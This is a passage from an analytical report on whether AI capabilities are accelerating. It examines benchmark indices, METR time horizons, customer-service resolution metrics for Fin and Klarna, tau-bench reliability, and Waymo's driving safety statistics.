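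Combined measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Narang and colleagues measured a related pattern in their transformers by calculating the rank correlation between how well each design predicted text and how well it did on three tasks. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the designs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarizing and 0.69 for answering factual questions. These were small models that differed in design, so the figures may not apply to successive generations of commercial models.

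Even a perfect correlation between scores on two tests wouldn't mean that the gains are equal. Suppose four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a coding test, and 10%, 11%, 12% and 13% on a test of handling insurance claims. The rank correlation is 1, because each new model is better at both. But scores rose by 60 points in coding and only 3 in handling claims. Someone who looked only at the correlation could greatly overestimate the improvement in handling claims.

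Benchmarks also leave out many kinds of work. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. It also notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks mostly don't test the main skills of either. A common factor found in mathematics, coding and science questions may therefore not extend to management or nursing.

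A benchmark also gives the model most of the information it needs, whereas an experienced employee draws on knowledge of the customers, the colleagues and the project's history. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon is closer to the amount of work a new employee or an outside contractor could do in that time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

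### When gains spread quickly

The cases so far suggest four conditions that make quick transfer more likely. They are a reasonable guide, not a tested theory.

For a gain in one application to carry over to another, the most important condition is probably that attempts are easy to check, because both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning need to score many of them. A digital setting also helps, since people can copy a better program to thousands of computers without building anything.

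Tolerance of error matters because a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. When METR has only an overall benchmark score, it assumes that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a model that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete 90% of nine-minute tasks, but 99% only of tasks that take about 36 seconds. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows how a model can score well on a benchmark and still be too unreliable to work alone.

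The last condition is that the new application's data is similar to the old one's. The bin-packing rules met the other three conditions. They ran on a computer, anyone could check them by counting bins, and a bad packing wasted only a little space. One of the rules still failed badly when the sizes of the items and bins changed.

Klarna's faster model training and Tesla's driving software are at opposite ends of the range:

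| Condition | Klarna's model training | Tesla's driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Time a training run and compare the results | Drive long distances to observe rare failures |
| Digital setting | Yes | No, the software controls a car |
| Tolerance of error | Engineers can discard a bad program | A mistake can injure someone |
| Similar data | The search works on the model it is meant to speed up | Roads, weather and traffic keep changing |

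The four conditions predict fast progress for Klarna and slow progress for Tesla, which fits the evidence. Klarna doubled its training speed after a three-week search, while Tesla's software took about 20 months to double the time between interventions. These results measure different things, so their ratio is meaningless. The cases also differ on all four conditions, so they can't show which condition matters most.

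A simulator can make a gain more likely to carry over to a physical problem by making proposed solutions easier to check. AlphaEvolve could work on power grids because a computer can test whether a proposed flow of electricity satisfies the equations. But a simulator can leave out faults that occur on a real grid, so a search may find a plan that works only in the simulation. Grid operators would still need to test the plan carefully before relying on it.

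## How acceleration is measured, and what general capability scores show

If machine learning and evolutionary search were speeding each other up, and the gains carried over widely enough, general measures of AI capability should rise faster and faster. Several of these measures did start rising faster in 2024. To judge whether feedback caused this, we need to know how large the change was, whether the pace has kept rising since, and how much of the change can be explained by growing inputs.

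### A test for acceleration

A test for acceleration needs a measure without a maximum score, because reaching that ceiling can make a self-improvement loop seem to level off. The ECI avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty. When the same models take an easy test and a hard one, Epoch AI can work out how much harder the second one is. It can then keep comparing new models once they all get nearly everything right on the easy test.

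The scale matters as much as the ceiling. A common formula for test results gives the chance of a right answer as:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly 1 unit a year, and every question on a test has a difficulty of 0:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right answers | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

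Ability grows at the same pace throughout, but the share of right answers rises by 7, 15 and 23 percentage points in the first three years, which looks like acceleration, and by 23, 15 and 7 in the last three, which looks like a slowdown.

On the ECI, a rise of 6.5 points corresponds to a 2.72-fold increase in training compute, the conversion assumed in calibrating the feedback threshold. A steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 8.6 every year. A straight line on this index means that equivalent compute is doubling at regular intervals, so acceleration would appear only as an upward bend.

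Once the scale is fixed, we can estimate the growth rate in successive periods. Two periods aren't enough, because a single step up and a continuing rise can look the same:

| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Continuing rise | 6 | 9 | 14 | 19 |

Both rows total 48 points, and in both, progress is faster in the last two years than in the first two. But the one-step row stopped accelerating after the second year. A new technique could produce a single step, whereas feedback that keeps getting stronger should produce a continuing rise.

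### One step in the ECI

Epoch AI publishes the score of every model that set a record when it came out. These are the average rates between some of those records:

| From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.8 | 3 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 15 |

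If the last period runs to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with a score of 167, its rate is 16 points a year. The rate seems to have changed once and then held steady.

The fivefold increase in the table depends too much on one old score, GPT-4's, which has a 90% interval of about 121 to 130. The rate in the first row could therefore be anything from almost zero to 7 points a year. Epoch AI fits a line through all ten record-setting models of the older type and gets 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, but warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The pace has therefore probably about doubled.

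Epoch's trend line for reasoning models also started about 4.7 points above its line for other models in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about nine months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the step more formally. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The slowest was a single straight line. The fastest was a hyperbola:

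score = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*)

This curve goes to infinity at the date *t*₀, so it represents an intelligence explosion in the strictest sense. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated. A curve that follows every past fluctuation does badly on this test, because the fluctuations don't continue.

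Progress clearly sped up on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. However, several curves that keep bending upwards fit individual measures almost as well. The data favor a one-time speedup, but they can't rule out gentle, continuing acceleration.

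More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because each record then appears sooner after developers achieve the capability behind it. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that spreads each gain evenly over the days between records, and reached the same main conclusions each time.

The fourth measure used results from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted these results best. This could be a real exception, since developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may be weaker in work that is harder to check.

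### Where the step came from

Within a few months of each other in 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute on each answer. People introduced these changes, and changes of this kind can happen without better models improving research, though such feedback may have helped developers make use of them.

Figures from OpenAI on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, fit this explanation. The company published its models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, on text they had not trained on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which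 came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress over that period must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large. Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. If both stages of training are now improving, the ECI could well step up again. But perplexity reflects only the first stage, and scores from models that divide text into tokens differently aren't directly comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it had little suitable text.

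### A possible second step

The latest score stands out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The rise from GPT-5's 150 to 174 averages about 19 points a year.

Epoch AI's September trend line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval. If the pace had not changed, a new record would be that high only about one time in 20.

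Two things weaken this evidence. First, Epoch changed its scoring method between the two dates, and Astra's score rose from 166 or 167, depending on which early analysis is used, to 169. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method moved scores by only about one point on average. But if recent models' scores rose by two or three points for any reason, the trend line would rise too, and 174 would be less surprising. Second, one model can be unusually good. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point" in the discussion of whether AI is speeding up its own development.

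If the pace really had risen from 14 to 19 points a year, typical new records would be 5 points above the old line after one year, which is still inside the interval for a single model. Several records in a row above the line would settle the question sooner than one very high score.

A single index can also rise for reasons that have little to do with feedback. Lee divides the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, a large part of AI research, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

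### Whether growing inputs explain the pace

Even a steady pace could contain feedback, so it helps to ask how fast the index should rise without any increase in feedback. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With a slope of 6.5 points per natural-log unit, the expected rise is:

6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 17 points a year

About 10 of these points come from compute and 7 from algorithms. The actual pace since September 2024 has been 14 to 16 points, so growing inputs could account for all of it.

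The same calculation fits the earlier period less well. If inputs had grown at the same rates in 2023 and early 2024, the index should have risen by 17 points a year then too, but it rose by only 3 to 8. Either the best models of that period grew more slowly than average or the formula leaves out something important, so one good match is weak evidence.

The match is also partly circular, because researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from capability scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on its own scale. Its estimates of the slope and of algorithmic progress imply that 4.5-fold growth in compute would add 0.25 units and better algorithms 0.30. The total, 0.55, is close to 0.6, as expected given the circularity.

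Repeating the same task gives a more direct measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to reach the prediction loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Using this rate instead of threefold gives an expected rise of 16 points. But the measurement covers only a small model and the first stage of training, so the agreement could be partly luck.

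None of these figures can rule out feedback, because the efficiency figure already includes whatever AI contributed to the research. The formula would give the same 17 points whether people achieved a threefold gain on their own or AI assistance raised a smaller gain to threefold. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If a factor of 1.9 applied to algorithmic progress everywhere, people alone would have managed only about a 1.8-fold gain, and AI would be adding about 3 of the 17 points, few enough to go unnoticed in the index.

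The pace could also be steady because AI helps more every year while new ideas get harder to find, and the two effects cancel out. The index also can't provide a direct test of self-sustaining acceleration, because outside inputs have been growing the whole time.

A slowdown in compute growth would therefore help show whether algorithmic progress is speeding up. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train the largest models need not follow the total, since companies can concentrate more of it on one model. But if growth in training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the formula would predict that the index would rise only 13 points a year. If the index kept rising by 16 or more, the most likely explanation would be faster algorithmic progress,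 which feedback could plausibly have caused.

### METR's time horizons

The time horizon has no fixed ceiling and a natural unit, so its doubling time is a good measure of pace. METR's table of January 2026 gives these figures:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

A single change of pace, rather than a continuing acceleration, would be enough to explain most of the fall in doubling times, because the three periods overlap. Every row includes the newest models, and successive rows only drop more of the older ones. For example, if the horizon had doubled every 350 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that, the average doubling time would be 190 days since 2019 and 118 days since 2023. This comparison is rough because METR fits lines instead of taking averages.

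Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at only 40%, much less than doubling times of 196 and 89 days imply. The date and size of such a speed-up depend on where the older trend begins. Either way, the timing fits the arrival of reasoning models.

The series can't show what has happened since the spring of 2026, because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough long tasks, including ones the model often fails. If a set contained only four tasks longer than 16 hours, two lucky attempts could raise a model's success rate on them from 25% to 75%. That could add many hours to the estimated horizon, or even make it impossible to calculate. Adding longer tasks would solve the problem, but people have to spend days on each one to find out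 how long it takes.

### Measures that disagree

The clearest case of a further speed-up is in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how well they carry out cyber tasks without help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute's newest results were above the earlier trend, while the ECI was still close to its own. A second acceleration would look like this at first, but a break from the trend at the end of a series could also turn out to be another single step. Cybersecurity is one of the first places where a narrow acceleration should appear, because an attack either works or fails.

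By contrast, *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), reports flat results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks. These tests matter more for feedback than most benchmarks do, because a model has to improve at research before it can speed research up. If Naam is right, much of the recent rise in general scores has not yet carried over to the work that would improve the next models. However, results on a very hard test can look flat even when models are improving. In the earlier example, a whole unit of ability raised the share of right answers only from 5% to 12%, a change that a small test could easily miss.

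Zhu's August 2026 analysis uses the price per completed task, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, and also finds a case against acceleration. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, a completed task costs $4 on average. A model that charges $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time lowers that to $3.33. Price is a useful check on the capability scores because a company can set a record by spending much more compute on every answer.

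However, Zhu's result depends on the period chosen. Suppose the price of a completed task falls from $100 to $50 in one year, to $10 in the next and to $5 in the third. The price falls by half, then by four-fifths, then by half again. Progress would therefore seem to speed up if we looked only at the first two years, and to slow down if we looked only at the last two. Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so they can fall quickly during a price war even if the technology has barely changed.

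## Customer service

Companies have used language models in customer service since at least 2020, and some publish figures on the results. Customer service is therefore a good place to check whether models have improved at ordinary work as their general capability scores have risen, and whether that improvement is speeding up. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI agents or want to show savings, so how they define success matters a lot.

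### What the systems do

An AI agent for customer service usually replies first. If a customer asks how long refunds take, it can find the answer in the company's help pages. If the customer asks about a particular refund, it has to look up the account. If the refund never went out, it can issue one, provided the company has connected it to the payment system. When it can't help, or the company's rules require a person, it hands the conversation to a human agent.

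Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, does all of these things. It started in March 2023 as a system that only answered questions from help pages, and Intercom later added actions such as processing refunds and updating accounts. These actions seem to matter, because Fin's customer guide *AI Resolution Rate* estimates that answers alone resolve only about 40–50% of conversations. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports that Intercom renamed itself Fin in May 2026, a month before Salesforce agreed to buy it.

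### A field study of AI assistance

The best field evidence is about an AI assistant that helped customer service workers instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 of these workers at one company. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the workers could ignore its suggestions.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. For example, one team might get the assistant in March and go from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved issues per hour by June, while a team without it goes from 2.0 to 2.1. The assistant would then probably account for 0.3 of the first team's gain, and something else, such as easier questions, for the other 0.1.

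Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34%, and suggested that the assistant spreads the best workers' methods to everyone else. This would explain why the best workers gained so little. It would also limit the total gain, because spreading existing methods can bring other workers up to the level of the best but not much further.

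The technology was also much older than today's. The assistant used a model based on GPT-3 and the data started in late 2020, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). There seems to be no comparable field study of a model from 2025 or 2026. The 15% gain is good evidence that an early assistant helped, but one measurement of one tool can't show whether such gains are growing.

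A new study would also have to account for changes in which questions workers get. Suppose half of all questions are easy and take a person 5 minutes, and the other half are hard and take 20. A worker who gets both kinds resolves 4.8 an hour. If an AI agent takes over the easy ones, the worker resolves only 3 an hour. If an AI assistant then cuts the time for a hard question to 16 minutes, the worker resolves 3.75 an hour, which is still below 4.8, so AI would seem to have reduced output per hour.

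### What counts as a resolution

For AI agents that work alone, the usual measure is the resolution rate:

resolution rate = conversations resolved without a person / conversations the AI agent was involved in

It's hard to know whether a problem has been solved, because many customers leave without saying. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 40 confirm that the answer helped, 30 ask for a person and 30 stop replying. The resolution rate is 70% if silence counts as success and 40% if it doesn't. The true figure is probably in between.

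Intercom usually counts a customer's silence as success. It charges for a resolution when Fin gives an answer and the customer doesn't ask for more help. On the phone, it counts a resolution if the caller gets at least one answer and the call then ends for any reason. In a forum thread called *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom confirmed that a conversation can count even if a human colleague replies after Fin does. Intercom has some safeguards, such as not counting a conversation in which the customer never replies to a clarifying question.

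Intercom also removes a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. But this misses customers who give up on the chat and send an email three days later, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Zendesk, a competitor, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI system check that the answer was relevant before counting a resolution, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. This is stricter, but a relevant answer can still fail to solve the problem.

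Companies may count far more issues as resolved than their customers do. Fin's guide cites Gartner surveys in which vendors reported resolving 65% of self-service requests, while 14% of customers felt their issue had been fully resolved. Self-service can include ordinary help pages, so these figures don't directly measure how well AI agents perform.

A company can also raise its AI agent's resolution rate by giving the agent only easy cases. Suppose the agent resolves 90% of 60 easy conversations and 20% of 40 hard ones, or 62 out of 100. If the company sends the hard ones straight to people, the agent's resolution rate rises from 62% to 90%, but it resolves only 54 conversations instead of 62.

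Dividing by all conversations avoids this problem. Intercom calls the result the automation rate. Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2025, Fin was involved in 97% of Intercom's own support conversations and resolved 83% of those, for an automation rate of 81%. But silence can inflate this rate too, and a company that makes an AI agent is likely to get better results from it than most of its customers do.

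### Fin's resolution rate over time

Intercom has published Fin's average resolution rate for years, which makes it one of the few deployed systems with a public record. These are the vendor's own figures, and outsiders can't check them:

| Date | Average resolution rate | Change per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 54% | |
| March 2026 | 67% | 3.6 points |
| May 2026 | 76%, with a narrower definition | Not comparable |
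| November 2026 | 76%, with the narrower definition | None |

The first figure comes from Intercom's website and the second from Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). The 13-point rise took almost 11 months, slightly faster than the one point a month the company usually claims.

The jump to 76% probably comes more from a change in which conversations are counted than from better service. A note in Fin's *Improve customer engagement with the #1 AI Agent* limits the 76% to conversations in which Fin had the opportunity to answer. In mid-May 2026, when that page already gave 76%, Fin's *Automate your customer service with the world's #1 AI Agent* still gave 67%. If both figures described the same performance, the new definition excluded about 12% of the conversations that the old one included (1 − 67/76).

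When the company moved its customers' reports to the new definition that summer, it explained the effect with an example. A business has 1,000 conversations, Fin is active in 750 of them, and it resolves 250. Because of the business's own rules, Fin gets a chance to answer in only 500. The old resolution rate is 250/750, or 33%, and the new one is 250/500, or 50%. The automation rate is 25% under both definitions. There are good reasons to separate failures from cases where Fin had no chance to answer, but joining the two series would show a sudden acceleration that never happened.

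The figure then stayed at 76% for six months. In November, Fin's website still claimed that the rate rises by 1% every month, which would have brought it to about 82%. The site's count of product updates ran only to June, so perhaps nobody had updated the resolution rate either. The record therefore shows roughly steady improvement up to March 2026, very little about the period since, and no sign of acceleration.

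### The effect of the ceiling

Because the resolution rate can't exceed 100%, it helps to look at the failure rate instead. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of conversations that Fin failed to resolve fell from 46% to 33%. At that pace, the failure rate halves about every 23 months. If this continued, the resolution rate would rise by 16.5 points in the next 23 months and by only 8.25 in the 23 months after that. Its growth would slow even though the failure rate kept halving at the same pace.

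By the same reasoning, a steady gain of one point a month would be a form of acceleration. One point removes about 2% of the failures when the rate is 54%, but about 4% when it is 76%. The pattern couldn't last, because the rate would reach 100% two years after it reached 76%. Some conversations will always need a person, for instance because the law or the company's rules require one, so the highest possible rate is below 100% and the gains should slow sooner.

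Fin is supposed to benefit from a feedback loop like those in evolutionary search. The company behind it describes a "flywheel" in which each conversation helps improve the system, and it trains its own models on millions of customer interactions. If this loop were getting stronger, we'd expect the monthly gains to grow, or at least each halving of the failures to take less time than the last. The company claims only a constant gain of one point a month.

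The effort behind that gain seems to be growing. The company released 226 product updates in 2025 and 191 in 2026 by June, which is 1.7 to 2 times the 2025 rate. Updates differ in size, and many probably don't affect the resolution rate. But if twice as many updates produce the same monthly gain, each one adds less than before, which fits the general finding that improvements get harder to find.

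### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, the payments company that later used AlphaEvolve to train one of its models faster, made the best-known claims about replacing support workers. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. Klarna also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, and by December the company had stopped hiring, Fortune (2024) reported.

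If 700 people had handled those 2.3 million chats, each would have dealt with about 3,300 a month, or roughly 150 per working day. Many of the chats must therefore have been short or simple.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, seemed to change course. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes him as saying that too much focus on cost had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial of remote workers who could log in when needed, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

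Many headlines treated this as proof that the AI project had failed. Siemiatkowski replied that AI was getting more of the work, according to OODAloop's *Klarna CEO*. The details partly support him. Klarna hoped the new workers would replace the few thousand people it employed through outside contractors, and the assistant still handled two-thirds of all inquiries. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat issues since the assistant's launch.

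But the assistant also handled two-thirds of the work in its first month, so its share hardly changed over more than a year in which general capability scores rose quickly. This is probably partly because the remaining work is different. CX Today recommends AI for routine questions about orders and payments, and people for disputes, complaints and customers in distress. A model can get much better at answering routine questions without taking over the work recommended for people.

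According to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a report by the investment research firm Sacra, Klarna claimed by early 2026 that its assistant did the work of more than 850 employees. The figure had risen from 700 in about two years, or about 10% a year. Even that may overstate the assistant's improvement, because it would also do more work if Klarna had more customers.

Salesforce made larger cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had eliminated 4,000 customer service roles in favor of AI agents, as ITPro reported in June 2026. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a reason to advertise the number. Job cuts also aren't evidence that customers get better service. In a survey that ITPro cites, more than two-thirds of customers lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI to deal with them, and half said the interactions didn't work.

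### Tests with simulated customers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing AI agents on customers whose goals they know in advance. In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The AI agent has tools and a list of company rules. After the conversation, the evaluator compares the company's database with the correct final state. An agent that cancels the wrong order fails even if its answer is polite, and silence doesn't count as success.

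Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If the agent has made *n* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate for one task is:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The benchmark averages the per-task values over all tasks.

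Reliability falls quickly as the number of attempts grows. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row:

| Success on each attempt | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all eight | 0.4% | 6% | 43% | 92% |

Here too, the choice of scale can make steady progress look sudden. Raising the single-attempt success rate from 50% to 70% adds about 5 points to the reliability score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds about 37.

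An agent with an average score of 90% can still score higher than 43% over eight attempts. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the other, its pass^8 is also 90%. A company could use that agent quite easily by sending the tenth kind of task to people. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten is much harder to use safely.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that even the best agents, using models such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. Those results are more than two years old, and current models almost certainly do much better.

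Newer versions of the test are harder or more varied. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the customer has tools too, as in a real call about a faulty phone. The agent can't change the phone's settings itself and has to guide the customer through each step. *CAST* (2026) describes another version, τ-trait, which adds telehealth tasks and customers with different personalities.

High scores on the original tests call for some caution. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks with no solution or no fixed right answer, and that τ-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models. If 5% of the tasks had no solution, even a perfect agent could score at most 95%.

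### From test scores to real service

Customers may see only part of the gains on these tests. A simulated customer has a clear goal, and the database contains everything the agent needs. A real company may have outdated help pages or refuse to let the agent issue refunds, and a better model can't fix either problem. According to Fin's guide, gaps in help pages are the most important thing for most companies using Fin to fix.

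Much of Fin's improvement also came from work on the product itself. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Intercom's leaders credited a 65% resolution rate to careful optimization and custom training, not to better base models. Fin also claims that one of its specialized models gets 15% more confirmed resolutions on complex tasks than Sonnet 5, a general model from Anthropic. If these claims are right, part of the progress in customer service depends on data and engineering that general capability scores don't measure.

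Some real improvements may not show up in the resolution rate. Fin reports that its Apex 2.0 model brought 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, yet the published average was 76% with both. That average may be out of date. It may also be that some customers who would once have left without comment now confirm that the answer helped. Intercom counts both silent exits and confirmations as resolutions, so this improvement would not change the rate.

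## Driving

In driving, unlike customer service, a mistake can kill someone, and outsiders can check more of the record. American regulators require companies to report driverless-car crashes, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage. Driving also provides a direct example of evolutionary search improving a learned model for a commercial product.

### Evolving a pedestrian detector

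In 2019, Waymo and DeepMind tried population-based training, which evolves training settings while the networks train, on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The network had to find more than 99% of the pedestrians with as few false alarms as possible. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) reports 24% fewer false alarms than with hand-tuned settings.

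The evolved settings also outperformed Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources. They succeeded partly because evolution could select directly for few false alarms at a fixed detection rate, which training with gradients can only approximate.

The tests used recorded scenes, so Waymo could run them on hundreds of machines and score every network every 15 minutes, as the search required. For the same reason, the result shows that the detector improved but doesn't show that the cars drove better. Waymo's cars also use other networks and methods to detect people.

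Chen adds that Waymo later applied the method to many of its models, but gives no figures for them. In 2020, researchers at Waymo and Google reported that an evolutionary search over ways of altering the training data made some detectors up to ten times as data-efficient as those trained on unaltered data. These gains are useful, but two results on different measures aren't enough to tell whether such gains are growing.

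### Why driving takes so long to check

Engineers can time a new kernel in seconds. A new version of driving software may have to cover millions of miles before it meets the situation in which it fails. If serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is:

chance of no failures = e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. To be 95% confident that a car fails no more than once per million miles, a company therefore needs three million miles without a failure. Each added digit of reliability takes ten times as many miles. Waymo drove about 51 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the tests would take:

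| Target: at most one failure per | Miles needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 5 days |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 8 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 18 months |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3 times the target to about 4.7 times. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, which puts fatal crashes near the bottom of the table. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers.

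A short record without failures can also make a system look safer than it is. The reinsurer Swiss Re found no injury claims against Waymo's cars in their first 3.8 million miles. By the rule above, that ruled out only rates higher than about one claim per 1.3 million miles. A later study of 25 million miles did find injury claims, though 92% fewer than for human drivers.

Small improvements are harder still to detect. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a new version cut that rate by 10%, the old and new versions would each have to drive roughly a billion miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant difference. Waymo therefore pools the miles of many software versions, so no one can tell from the public record what effect any one update had.

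Simulation is much faster. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can test only the situations its designers include, and it may get other people's reactions wrong.

### Rides and miles

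Waymo's paid rides grew very quickly at first. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) puts the weekly number at over 400,000 in February 2026. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) analyses figures from California's regulator for later months.

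| Period | Weekly rides at start | Weekly rides at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 15 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California only | 238,000 | 357,000 | 21 months |

Percentage growth has slowed a lot. But over the first two periods, the number of weekly rides added per month rose from about 10,000 to 15,000, so a graph of rides would have kept getting steeper while the doubling time tripled. The last row leaves out the newer cities in other states, where growth may be faster.

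Mileage shows a similar slowdown. EVMagz gives 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) carries the total three months later. Waymo's own page has since given totals up to December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Atlanta joined the total only in March, so the fairest comparison covers the other four areas, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area:

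| Quarter | Driverless miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 31 million | |
| October to December 2025 | 43.7 million | +41% |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 million | +2% |
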